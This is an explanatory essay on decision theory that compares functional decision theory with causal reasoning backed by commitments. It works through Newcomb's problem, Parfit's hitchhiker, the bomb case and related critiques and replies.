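# Functional decision theory or commitments: which decision procedure would advanced agents adopt?

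## Predictions, promises and what it means to adopt a decision procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, government or computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. In most everyday choices, the rival theories recommend the same act. They disagree when somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, because others' expectations can then help or harm the agent before it has done anything. Lenders, negotiators and enemies make rough predictions about one another, but agents that could inspect each other's workings might predict far more accurately.

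People disagree about how very capable agents would handle such situations. Some think these agents would all adopt functional decision theory (FDT), which means choosing as if they were selecting the output of their own decision function wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Others think an agent can keep ordinary causal reasoning and get the same benefits by binding itself in advance. Both sides argue over Newcomb's problem, which involves boxes of money, and Parfit's hitchhiker, which involves a lift out of the desert.

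### Expected utility and two readings of "if"

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

Choosing an option because it does better in every case is sound reasoning only if the choice does not affect how likely each case is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His reasoning ignores the fact that studying changes his chance of passing.

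But "if" can be read in two ways. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first result doesn't cause the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts links of this kind. It reads "if" as an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of an outcome given that one has performed the act, and recommends the act with the highest expected utility on that basis. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes, and recommends the act whose effects have the highest expected utility.

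A standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, retell with numbers. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them lung cancer. An EDT agent that would enjoy smoking abstains, because lighting up would be bad news about its arteries. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining does nothing to the lesion. Most people side with the smoker here. (There are refinements of EDT on which the agent smokes after all.)

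### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box.

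| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the evidential expected utility of one-boxing is *p* × 1,000,000. For two-boxing it is *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

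The causal calculation ignores the predictor's accuracy because nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. The table shows the same difference in each column, so taking both boxes *dominates* taking one.

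So CDT agents take both boxes, the predictor foresees it, and they usually get $1,000 while one-boxers get far more. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that any one-boxer facing a full box would have done better still by taking both. Many concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a person who expects to meet the predictor could rationally cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Much of the later argument depends on how far that concession extends.

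Choices with this structure are called Newcomblike problems. In each, part of the outcome depends on a prediction of the choice, or on something else that correlates with the choice but is not caused by it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Readers who find the boxes contrived may prefer the case of an ordinary promise in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver about, a stranger, a large reward once she has taken him home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. She can see this in his face, and he spends the night in the desert.

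Parfit argued that the man stranded in the desert could not simply decide, while still there, to keep his word, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do.

The commonly used version has higher stakes, and Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for it. A driver offers a dying agent a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000.

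Once a CDT agent reaches the city, it will refuse to pay, because paying costs $1,000 and can no longer cause its rescue. In the desert it can foresee this refusal, so its promise to pay is a lie, and the driver will almost certainly notice. If she gives a lift to everyone whose promise she judges honest and to no one else, an agent that would refuse to pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent that would pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and its life in the other, an expected loss of $10,990. An EDT agent does no better than a CDT agent, because by the time it reaches the city it already knows that it is safe, and paying would be evidence only that it had lost $1,000.

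Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver may only need to be fairly good at reading faces. At these stakes, a willingness to pay is worth having even if it raises the chance of rescue by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Economists would describe this problem as a conflict between *ex ante* judgements, which use what the agent knew before the uncertainty resolved, and *ex post* judgements, which use what in fact happened. It is far better ex ante to be an agent that pays, but once the agent is safe in the city, it is better ex post to keep the $1,000. A CDT agent compares acts at the moment of acting, so it keeps the money, even though in the desert it would have strongly preferred to be sure of paying.

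### Binding oneself

If a CDT agent can sign an enforceable contract to pay $1,000 for the ride to the city, it will sign. It chooses acts by their effects, and signing causes it to get the ride that saves its life. It needs no new theory of rationality to do this. It failed in the original story because it had no way to bind itself.

A commitment, in this sense, is a step an agent takes now that removes some of its own later options or attaches a penalty to them. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic treatment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that having fewer options can be an advantage in a negotiation because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

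His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, and the man would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher wouldn't convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, and he would walk away. Because the bet makes any price above $16,000 worse for him than not buying, a seller who has seen it can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

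Promises work by the same mechanism. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Schelling explained this right as the power to make a promise, since a company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow. The hitchhiker is in a similar position, because the driver will not rescue him without a credible promise to pay.

Someone who threatens mutual harm would rather not carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. He still has a reason to bind himself to it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. To be believed, he has to give himself an incentive to carry it out if the threat fails.

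All of this depends on the other side finding out in time. A buyer whose bet stays secret gives up his flexibility and gains nothing, and even a bet the seller knows about is weak if the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. Commitments have other drawbacks too, including the risk that both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions.

### Three games

In Newcomb's problem and the desert case, only one party faces a puzzle. When both sides choose, the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Three small games recur in the debate. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

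In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists the traditional names for the four payoffs: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting yields more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. If the players move at the same time, a binding promise to cooperate from only one of them doesn't help, because the other can defect and get 5. Schelling observed that in this case both players need to be able to make enforceable promises.

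Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each player does best to swerve if the other dares and to dare if the other swerves. This gives two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which they dare. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random with even odds. Each then averages 2, and they crash a quarter of the time. Chicken is a natural example of a game in which commitment helps. If one driver is going too fast to stop and the other realises it, the other has to swerve, and the reckless driver gets 4.

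In the Ultimatum game, a proposer names a split of $10 in whole dollars, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that considers only the current offer gains by accepting any positive sum, so a proposer who expects this need offer only $1. But there are other Nash equilibria. In one, the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer offers $5, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists are suspicious of this equilibrium because it rests on a threat the responder would regret carrying out. If it refused an offer of $4, it would lose $4 and gain nothing. A responder that could visibly bind itself to refuse would make its threat credible, and could hold out for as much as $9.

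### What "adopt" can mean

The question of which decision procedure advanced agents would adopt conflates three questions. The first is by what standard an act is rational. The second is which procedure a designer would build into an agent, or the agent would build into itself if it could. The third is which procedures survive evolution, training or competition.

The correct decision procedure can differ from the best one to install in an agent. In an example from Parfit, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little left to do but flee. Parfit argued that, on any plausible theory, taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He called this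 "rational irrationality". A causal decision theorist can likewise hold, without contradiction, that two-boxing is the rational act in Newcomb's problem and that anyone building a machine to face the predictor should build one that one-boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not separate the two questions. They expect a correct decision theory to recommend its own use, and they think poorly of one that tells agents to stop following it at the first opportunity. If it is rational to precommit to an act, they argue, it is also rational to behave as though one had precommitted. Parfit had used the drugged man as a counterexample to a similar principle, that it can never be irrational to act on a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. The case counts against that principle as a general rule. It seems weaker against the hitchhiker who pays, because he is lucid when he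 reaches the city and can explain that he would not be there if he were someone who would refuse.

Selection can favor a disposition without anyone endorsing it, and which disposition it favors depends on the environment. If drivers can reliably tell from an agent's face whether it will pay, most of the agents that reach the city are payers. But if drivers pick up everyone they meet, agents that refuse to pay have the advantage, because they end each trip $1,000 better off.

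Writers on this subject often appear to contradict one another when they are answering different questions. Philosophers who defend two-boxing are usually making a claim about which choice is correct. Those who say that commitments are enough are usually describing how a causal agent would modify itself if it expected to face a predictor. The forecast that capable agents will all arrive at FDT is about which procedure agents will install in themselves or be selected for, yet much of the argument for it concerns which procedure is correct. A causal decision theorist and an advocate of FDT may therefore agree completely about what kind of agent to build to face a predictor tomorrow, and disagree only about whether taking both boxes is rational. They also disagree about what an agent should do if it had no chance to bind itself before the predictor made her prediction.

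## Functional decision theory and the case that capable agents would adopt it

Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted a theory that would serve an agent well even if it never had a chance to commit itself in advance. In their view, the hitchhiker who reaches the city should pay, and the agent facing Newcomb's boxes should take only one, whether or not they committed to doing so beforehand. They get this result by changing what the agent imagines when it weighs its options.

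### The rule

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility. They differ in the hypothetical situations that the agent compares. Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal rule as

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )

and their own rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( **FDT(P, G, x)** = a ) )

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, x is the agent's observations, a is the action under consideration, and V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | …) is the average value of V given whatever follows the bar, and argmaxₐ picks the action with the highest average.

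The operator do(…) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to a in its model of the world, recalculates everything it can reach by following arrows from Act, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of the opaque box, so imagining a different act doesn't change the contents. This is why CDT recommends two-boxing.

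In the FDT formula, the bold expression is a variable in the agent's own model. It stands for the answer the agent's decision procedure gives from these beliefs and observations. When the agent sets this variable, its act changes, along with anything else that depends on the same answer. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The self-reference is harmless because an agent can name the answer before knowing what it is.

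The two rules also handle observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what it has seen and discards every possibility that the observation rules out. An FDT agent keeps those possibilities. It uses the observation to pick which variable to set, since its procedure's answer on seeing a full box can differ from its answer on seeing an empty one.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs an account of what else changes when the output of a decision function changes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two events are subjunctively dependent when their outcomes depend on the same computation, whether or not either event causes the other.

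Their example of subjunctive dependence is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither machine affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that match is only a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first one's owner had bought a green calculator instead. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

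A predictor with a good model of an agent is like a second calculator working out the same sum. An FDT agent's graph therefore has arrows from its decision function to both its act and the prediction. If the agent sets the function's output to "one-box", the opaque box is probably full, and if it sets the output to "two-box", the box is probably empty, so it takes one box. The agent thinks it is a mistake to imagine a different choice while holding an accurate prediction fixed, just as it is a mistake to imagine one calculator giving a different sum while the other does not. It can think this without believing that a signal travels back in time.

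EDT gives the same answer as FDT here, but the two theories disagree when a correlation doesn't come from a shared computation. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so under FDT the smoker may smoke. A harder test for EDT involves a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he wrote because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. Under EDT, she should pay, because once she has the letter, paying would be proof that she has no termites. Under FDT and CDT, she should refuse. According to FDT, her willingness to pay affects when such letters arrive, but not whether she has termites.

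### The hitchhiker, step by step

The hitchhiker, with the same odds and stakes as before, has reached the city and must decide whether to hand over the $1,000.

1. The agent picks out the relevant variable, which is the answer its procedure gives on observing that it is safely in the city. The payment depends on this answer. So does the driver's decision in the desert, because in judging the promise she was in effect predicting the answer.
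2. It sets the answer to "pay". The driver then almost certainly believes the promise, and the expected loss is $10,990.
3. It sets the answer to "refuse". The driver then almost certainly spots the lie and leaves the agent to die, and the expected loss is $990,000.
4. It pays.

The calculation gives weight to deaths in the desert even though the agent can see that it is alive in the city. A CDT agent has discarded those possibilities, so it compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing.

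Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If we assume that the agent takes both boxes when it finds one empty, the FDT calculation gives an expected $990,010 for an agent that would leave the $1,000, compared with $11,000 for one that would take it. So an FDT agent takes only the million, even though it can see the $1,000. Many people who would pay the driver find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from framing, or from the feeling that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life.

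### Timeless, updateless and logical

FDT belongs to a family called logical decision theories, which count the logical as well as the causal consequences of a decision. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) was an earlier member. Another was updateless decision theory, which grew out of a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place. In a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the MIRI researcher Abram Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this kind and said its vagueness was partly deliberate.

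"Functional" and "updateless" name separate ideas. A functional agent holds that predictions and copies of its reasoning vary with its choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, even afterwards. The functional idea is enough to justify one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the agent has learned nothing about the contents of the box. It is not enough to justify paying the driver in the desert case, because an agent could accept that the driver had modelled its procedure and still reason that, since it is now safe, only the $1,000 is at stake.

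FDT, as the formula defines it, is already updateless to this extent because it never conditions on the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that goes further by selecting a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. They think the difference matters only when several agents are choosing.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by her original beliefs, and that this is plainly the wrong advice. Demski replied that the best plan by her original beliefs is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. An updateless agent acts differently from an ordinary one only when its response to an observation affects what happens in possibilities where it never makes that observation.

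### Why capable agents might converge on it

To commit itself, an agent must foresee the problem, then find, pay for and use a binding device before the other party makes a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call reliance on such arrangements "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". An FDT agent works out on the spot what it would have wanted to commit itself to, and does that. It therefore loses nothing if it first hears of Newcomb's predictor after the boxes have been filled, when it is too late for a causal agent to benefit from a commitment.

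FDT agents also have no reason to avoid information. An EDT agent that knew it was about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If it couldn't see whether the box held the million, it would take only that box. The predictor would foresee this, and so would probably have filled the box. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice would lead an agent to pay to avoid information.

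Levinstein and Soares add a case, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a causal agent turns down help that is still available after the prediction. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death predicted yesterday which city the man would be in, and he predicts the man's own choices perfectly. The man, who values his life at $1,000, can stay, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1 for a truly random coin and flip it to choose between the cities. He is certain to die unless he uses the coin, which gives him an even chance of surviving.

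CDT treats Death's location as fixed. Whatever probability the man gives to Death being in each city, at least one city seems to offer a 50% or better chance of survival, worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $499, so he keeps his dollar and dies. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, but in the versions they examine, the man acts on survival odds he knows are false.

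An agent that can see itself losing in this way has a reason to change its decision procedure, and an agent capable enough to rewrite itself could act on that reason. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent would not want to switch, because it would conclude that if it had used a different procedure, others would have predicted it differently and treated it worse. They expect the pressure to change to be strongest among AI systems, since programs are easier to copy and often easier to predict than people. Together, these claims lead to the forecast that capable agents will converge, because they will notice their losses, fix the causes, and stop when they reach a procedure that gives them no further reason to change.

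The argument is weakest in explaining why agents would adopt FDT in particular. Losing gives an agent a reason to change its decision procedure, but a narrower change might stop the same losses. To show that agents would end up with FDT, its advocates need it to do at least as well as any rival. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem and not on how it reaches its decisions. Doing badly against a tyrant who fines FDT's followers would therefore not count against the theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness exactly. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would act looks unfair to that agent, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

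The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a neutral definition of a fair decision problem. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz also points out that an engineer could get some of FDT's benefits by changing what an agent wants. For example, a causal agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT in a world like ours.

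MacAskill adds that no agent with limited computing power could apply any of these theories to every choice, so the best procedure for a real agent would be a collection of rules of thumb suited to its surroundings. The forecast could still hold, because an agent following such rules might still act as FDT prescribes wherever prediction matters. Whether it does would depend on how often it meets accurate predictors and what those predictors reward.

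### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Few academic philosophers have taken up FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) claims that only a handful of decision theorists accept the theory. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his main complaints. His most technical complaint concerns what an FDT agent has to imagine.

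A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's procedure outputs "one-box", then to consider two-boxing the agent must suppose that the procedure outputs "two-box", which is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to anything other than 7336. In mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. Schwarz says that by this standard it is true that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but also true that it would contain a million dollars, or a round square.

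He also worries that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. This threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a standard theorem in support of expected utility, due to the philosopher James Joyce, also covers FDT. He further objects that they don't explain what stays fixed when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem. For example, they don't say whether FDT would then also give a different answer in the next problem.

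Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may turn out to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to handle only a narrow range of questions, mainly how someone's prediction would change if the agent's own answer did. Levinstein and Soares say that on any adequate theory, all copies of a function will change together, and that this is enough to settle the cases they discuss.

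The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent as almost certain that it will one-box. They also choose where the arrows go in their worked examples, and one-boxing follows from the rule once they draw an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. They give no method for discovering such arrows from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

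The gap affects Newcomb's problem, the central example. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT recommends two-boxing against a predictor who relies only on eye colour. Yet when Death uses a reliable appointment book to look up where his victims will be, they treat the book as dependent on the victim's algorithm. They say a full theory would have to settle when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm and how similar two algorithms must be.

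Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suggests that FDT and CDT may disagree less over Newcomb's problem than they seem to. He argues that a predictor using present-day methods would have to rely on statistical patterns, and that taking both boxes is then rational. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the person choosing could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. CDT would then recommend taking one box, because her choice might cause the predictor to fill it. If Neal is right, the two theories agree when the predictor uses crude statistics and when it runs a full simulation. They would disagree over predictors in between, where it is least clear what FDT recommends.

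Schwarz proposes a repair in which an agent supposes that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice in this problem, rather than that FDT gives a certain answer. This supposition can be true, since some possible agents do make that choice. The change would work for predictors who study the agent itself. It is less clear that it would preserve the link to a distant stranger who happens to run the same procedure, which FDT's advocates also want.

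### The bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants FDT's suppositions and attacks its recommendations. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

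Under FDT, the agent takes the left box. If its procedure is to go left even when it sees the bomb, the predictor will almost always have foreseen this and put no bomb there, so the agent pays nothing. If its procedure is to go right, it almost always pays $100. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, the expected cost of going left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Going right would be the better policy only if it valued its life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

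MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. It says that an agent who knows for certain what situation it is in and what each act will bring should take the act with the best result. The agent here can see that taking one box means death and taking the other costs $100. Schwarz makes a similar argument about a man who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The man might have avoided blackmail by being someone who refuses to pay, but he no longer has that option.

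Demski replies that MacAskill judges the agent too late, once it already faces the bomb. In Demski's view, anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and should judge them by how they do over that whole process. By that standard, going left is the best policy, and the agent facing the bomb is the one unlucky case in a trillion trillion. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the grounds that the agent and the predictor in a Newcomblike problem depend on the same decision procedure (subjunctive dependence), so it makes no sense to vary the choice and hold the prediction fixed.

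Another commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the story leaves unclear whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw none, it would have gone left. A real agent that sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and even an updateless agent will go right. The objection to FDT works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing exactly this situation, and FDT still recommends the box with the bomb.

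Demski shows that going left is the better policy, which MacAskill can accept, but does not explain why an agent that knows it is in the one bad case should give any weight to the others. MacAskill does not find prior expectations a compelling standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz distinguishes two ways of comparing agents. If we compare agents that face the same choice, the causal agent does better because it survives. If we also count how often each kind of agent ends up facing that choice, the FDT agent usually does better. Schwarz prefers the first comparison but admits he cannot prove it is the right one.

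Schwarz argues that FDT also does badly in another case, even when we take into account how agents come to face the choice. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows it would make him miserable, though he would still be glad to exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So under FDT he should have the child and be miserable. One reader replied that FDT does better because it makes such people more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. To settle this, a defender of FDT would have to say whether a man who already exists should count his own birth among the things at stake.

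The bomb is less of a problem for the forecast that capable agents would adopt FDT than for the claim that FDT is correct. If a causal agent had heard about the boxes before the predictor ran her simulation, it would have bound itself to go left, since that would save it $100 at a negligible risk. If the predictor then made her one mistake, it would burn just as the FDT agent does. The two agents would choose differently only if the causal agent had never bound itself.

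MacAskill's remarks on which decision theory he would want a child to follow fit this. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes and he did not know the contents, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she did not, he would hope she followed CDT. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for agents that settle on a procedure before they learn what others have predicted about them.

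## The case for causal reasoning with commitments

An agent that chooses its decision procedure before anyone has predicted it could remain a causal decision theorist instead of adopting FDT. It could commit in advance to whichever policy it expects to work best, as the causal hitchhiker would by signing an enforceable contract.

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor who is right 99% of the time will examine it on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. Without a commitment, the agent will take both boxes and end up $979,000 worse off on average than a one-boxer. On Monday, then, it should be willing to pay up to that amount for a device that will force it to take only one box. With the device, it will win as much as an FDT agent, minus the device's price. So the success of one-boxers against predictors doesn't show that an agent must reason as FDT does when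 it chooses between the boxes.

### Commitments with causal benefits

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that if a policy is worth following ex ante even though it sometimes turns out badly ex post, a causal agent could have committed to it. He makes this argument while discussing how advanced AI systems might bargain, in response to the claim that agents with "acausal" decision theories, such as EDT and FDT, will acquire more resources than causal agents. He is drawn to one-boxing and says he accepted the argument reluctantly.

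DiGiovanni discusses a job interview example that Soares had used to show that Newcomblike problems are common in ordinary life. A candidate who knows she is going to act boldly looks more confident, so the interviewer likes her more. Soares concluded that she should resolve to be bold. DiGiovanni agrees, but he thinks CDT explains why, because her resolution causes her confident manner, which causes the interviewer to like her. If she arrives feeling shy and hasn't resolved to be bold, a bold answer can improve the rest of the interview but can't undo the impression she has already made.

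Soares added that a causal agent that made this resolution would need something besides causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni replies that the resolution has removed timid behaviour from the agent's options, so she doesn't violate CDT by being bold. This assumes a resolution strong enough to remove an option, and many human resolutions are weaker. That weakness may not matter in an interview, because being bold usually helps at the time anyway. It matters much more to the hitchhiker, who would save $1,000 by backing out.

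In another of Soares's cases, Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two equally likely trades. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They cannot make side payments. Once they see the offer, one of them has a selfish reason to refuse, but beforehand a joint policy of accepting either trade has an expected value of $499,999.50 for each. Soares says that followers of logical decision theories will accept whichever trade comes up. DiGiovanni answers that causal agents could commit to the same policy. If Bob has made no commitment and doesn't decide to cooperate until he sees the bad trade, somebody has to show that his decision is linked to Alice's, and the fact that both consult the same theory isn't enough to show this.

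The agent uses CDT to decide which commitments to make and to make every choice that no commitment covers. It differs from an FDT agent in *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks the agent for $100. On heads she pays it $10,000, but only if she predicted that it would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent that hears about the game early enough should bind itself to pay, because doing so causes her to expect payment and the policy is worth $4,950 on average. If the agent first hears of the game when she shows it tails and asks for the money, it never had a chance to influence her prediction. DiGiovanni's agent therefore keeps its $100, while an updateless agent still pays.

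DiGiovanni compares this with consequentialism in ethics. A person who follows a rule because doing so has good consequences is still a consequentialist, even if the rule sometimes requires an act that turns out badly. Similarly, an agent that makes a commitment because of its effects is still following CDT.

### One commitment for every case

An agent that binds itself one case at a time will miss some cases. Suppose a causal agent often crosses deserts and has bound itself to pay any driver who rescues it from one. One day its boat sinks. A fisherman who reads faces well offers to take it ashore for $1,000, payable in port. The agent's commitment covers only deserts, and it cannot make another one in the water. Both the agent and the fisherman foresee that it will not pay once ashore, so he leaves. If the agent had bound itself to repay anyone who helped it in return for a promise, he would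 probably have taken it aboard. At the odds and stakes of the desert case, the broader commitment is worth $979,010 in this one emergency.

Schmied's 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* takes this broadening to its limit with a single "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied says this gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, even in the bomb case. But the agent acts out of loyalty to its earlier self, so it does not have to believe that its choice changes the past, that it is acting for versions of itself in other realities, or that burning to death is rational. Schmied suggests that decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

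The exact content of the great commitment remains open, and Schmied treats much of the technical work on updatelessness as an attempt to specify it. An agent also still needs a decision theory to judge which policy it would have been good to commit to, because EDT and CDT can disagree about what would follow from each policy when the other party resembles the agent. On whether people can make such a commitment at all, Schmied points out that someone may get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Schmied considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment at the cost of their life.

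Schmied offers this view only as a way to make FDT's recommendations easier to accept, and says that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysics. One reader thought it conceded too much even as a teaching device. The reader thought nobody should accept that rational people must make themselves irrational before ruling out a simpler account, on which people simply always do what is rational.

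### Is it rational to keep a commitment?

Philosophers were arguing about similar proposals long before FDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. He compared two dispositions in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A "straightforward maximiser" always picks the act that is best for it, so it defects. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If people can recognise each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, on the payoffs given earlier, and a straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1. McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the constrained maximiser benefits from the opportunities its disposition opens up, not from its later choices.

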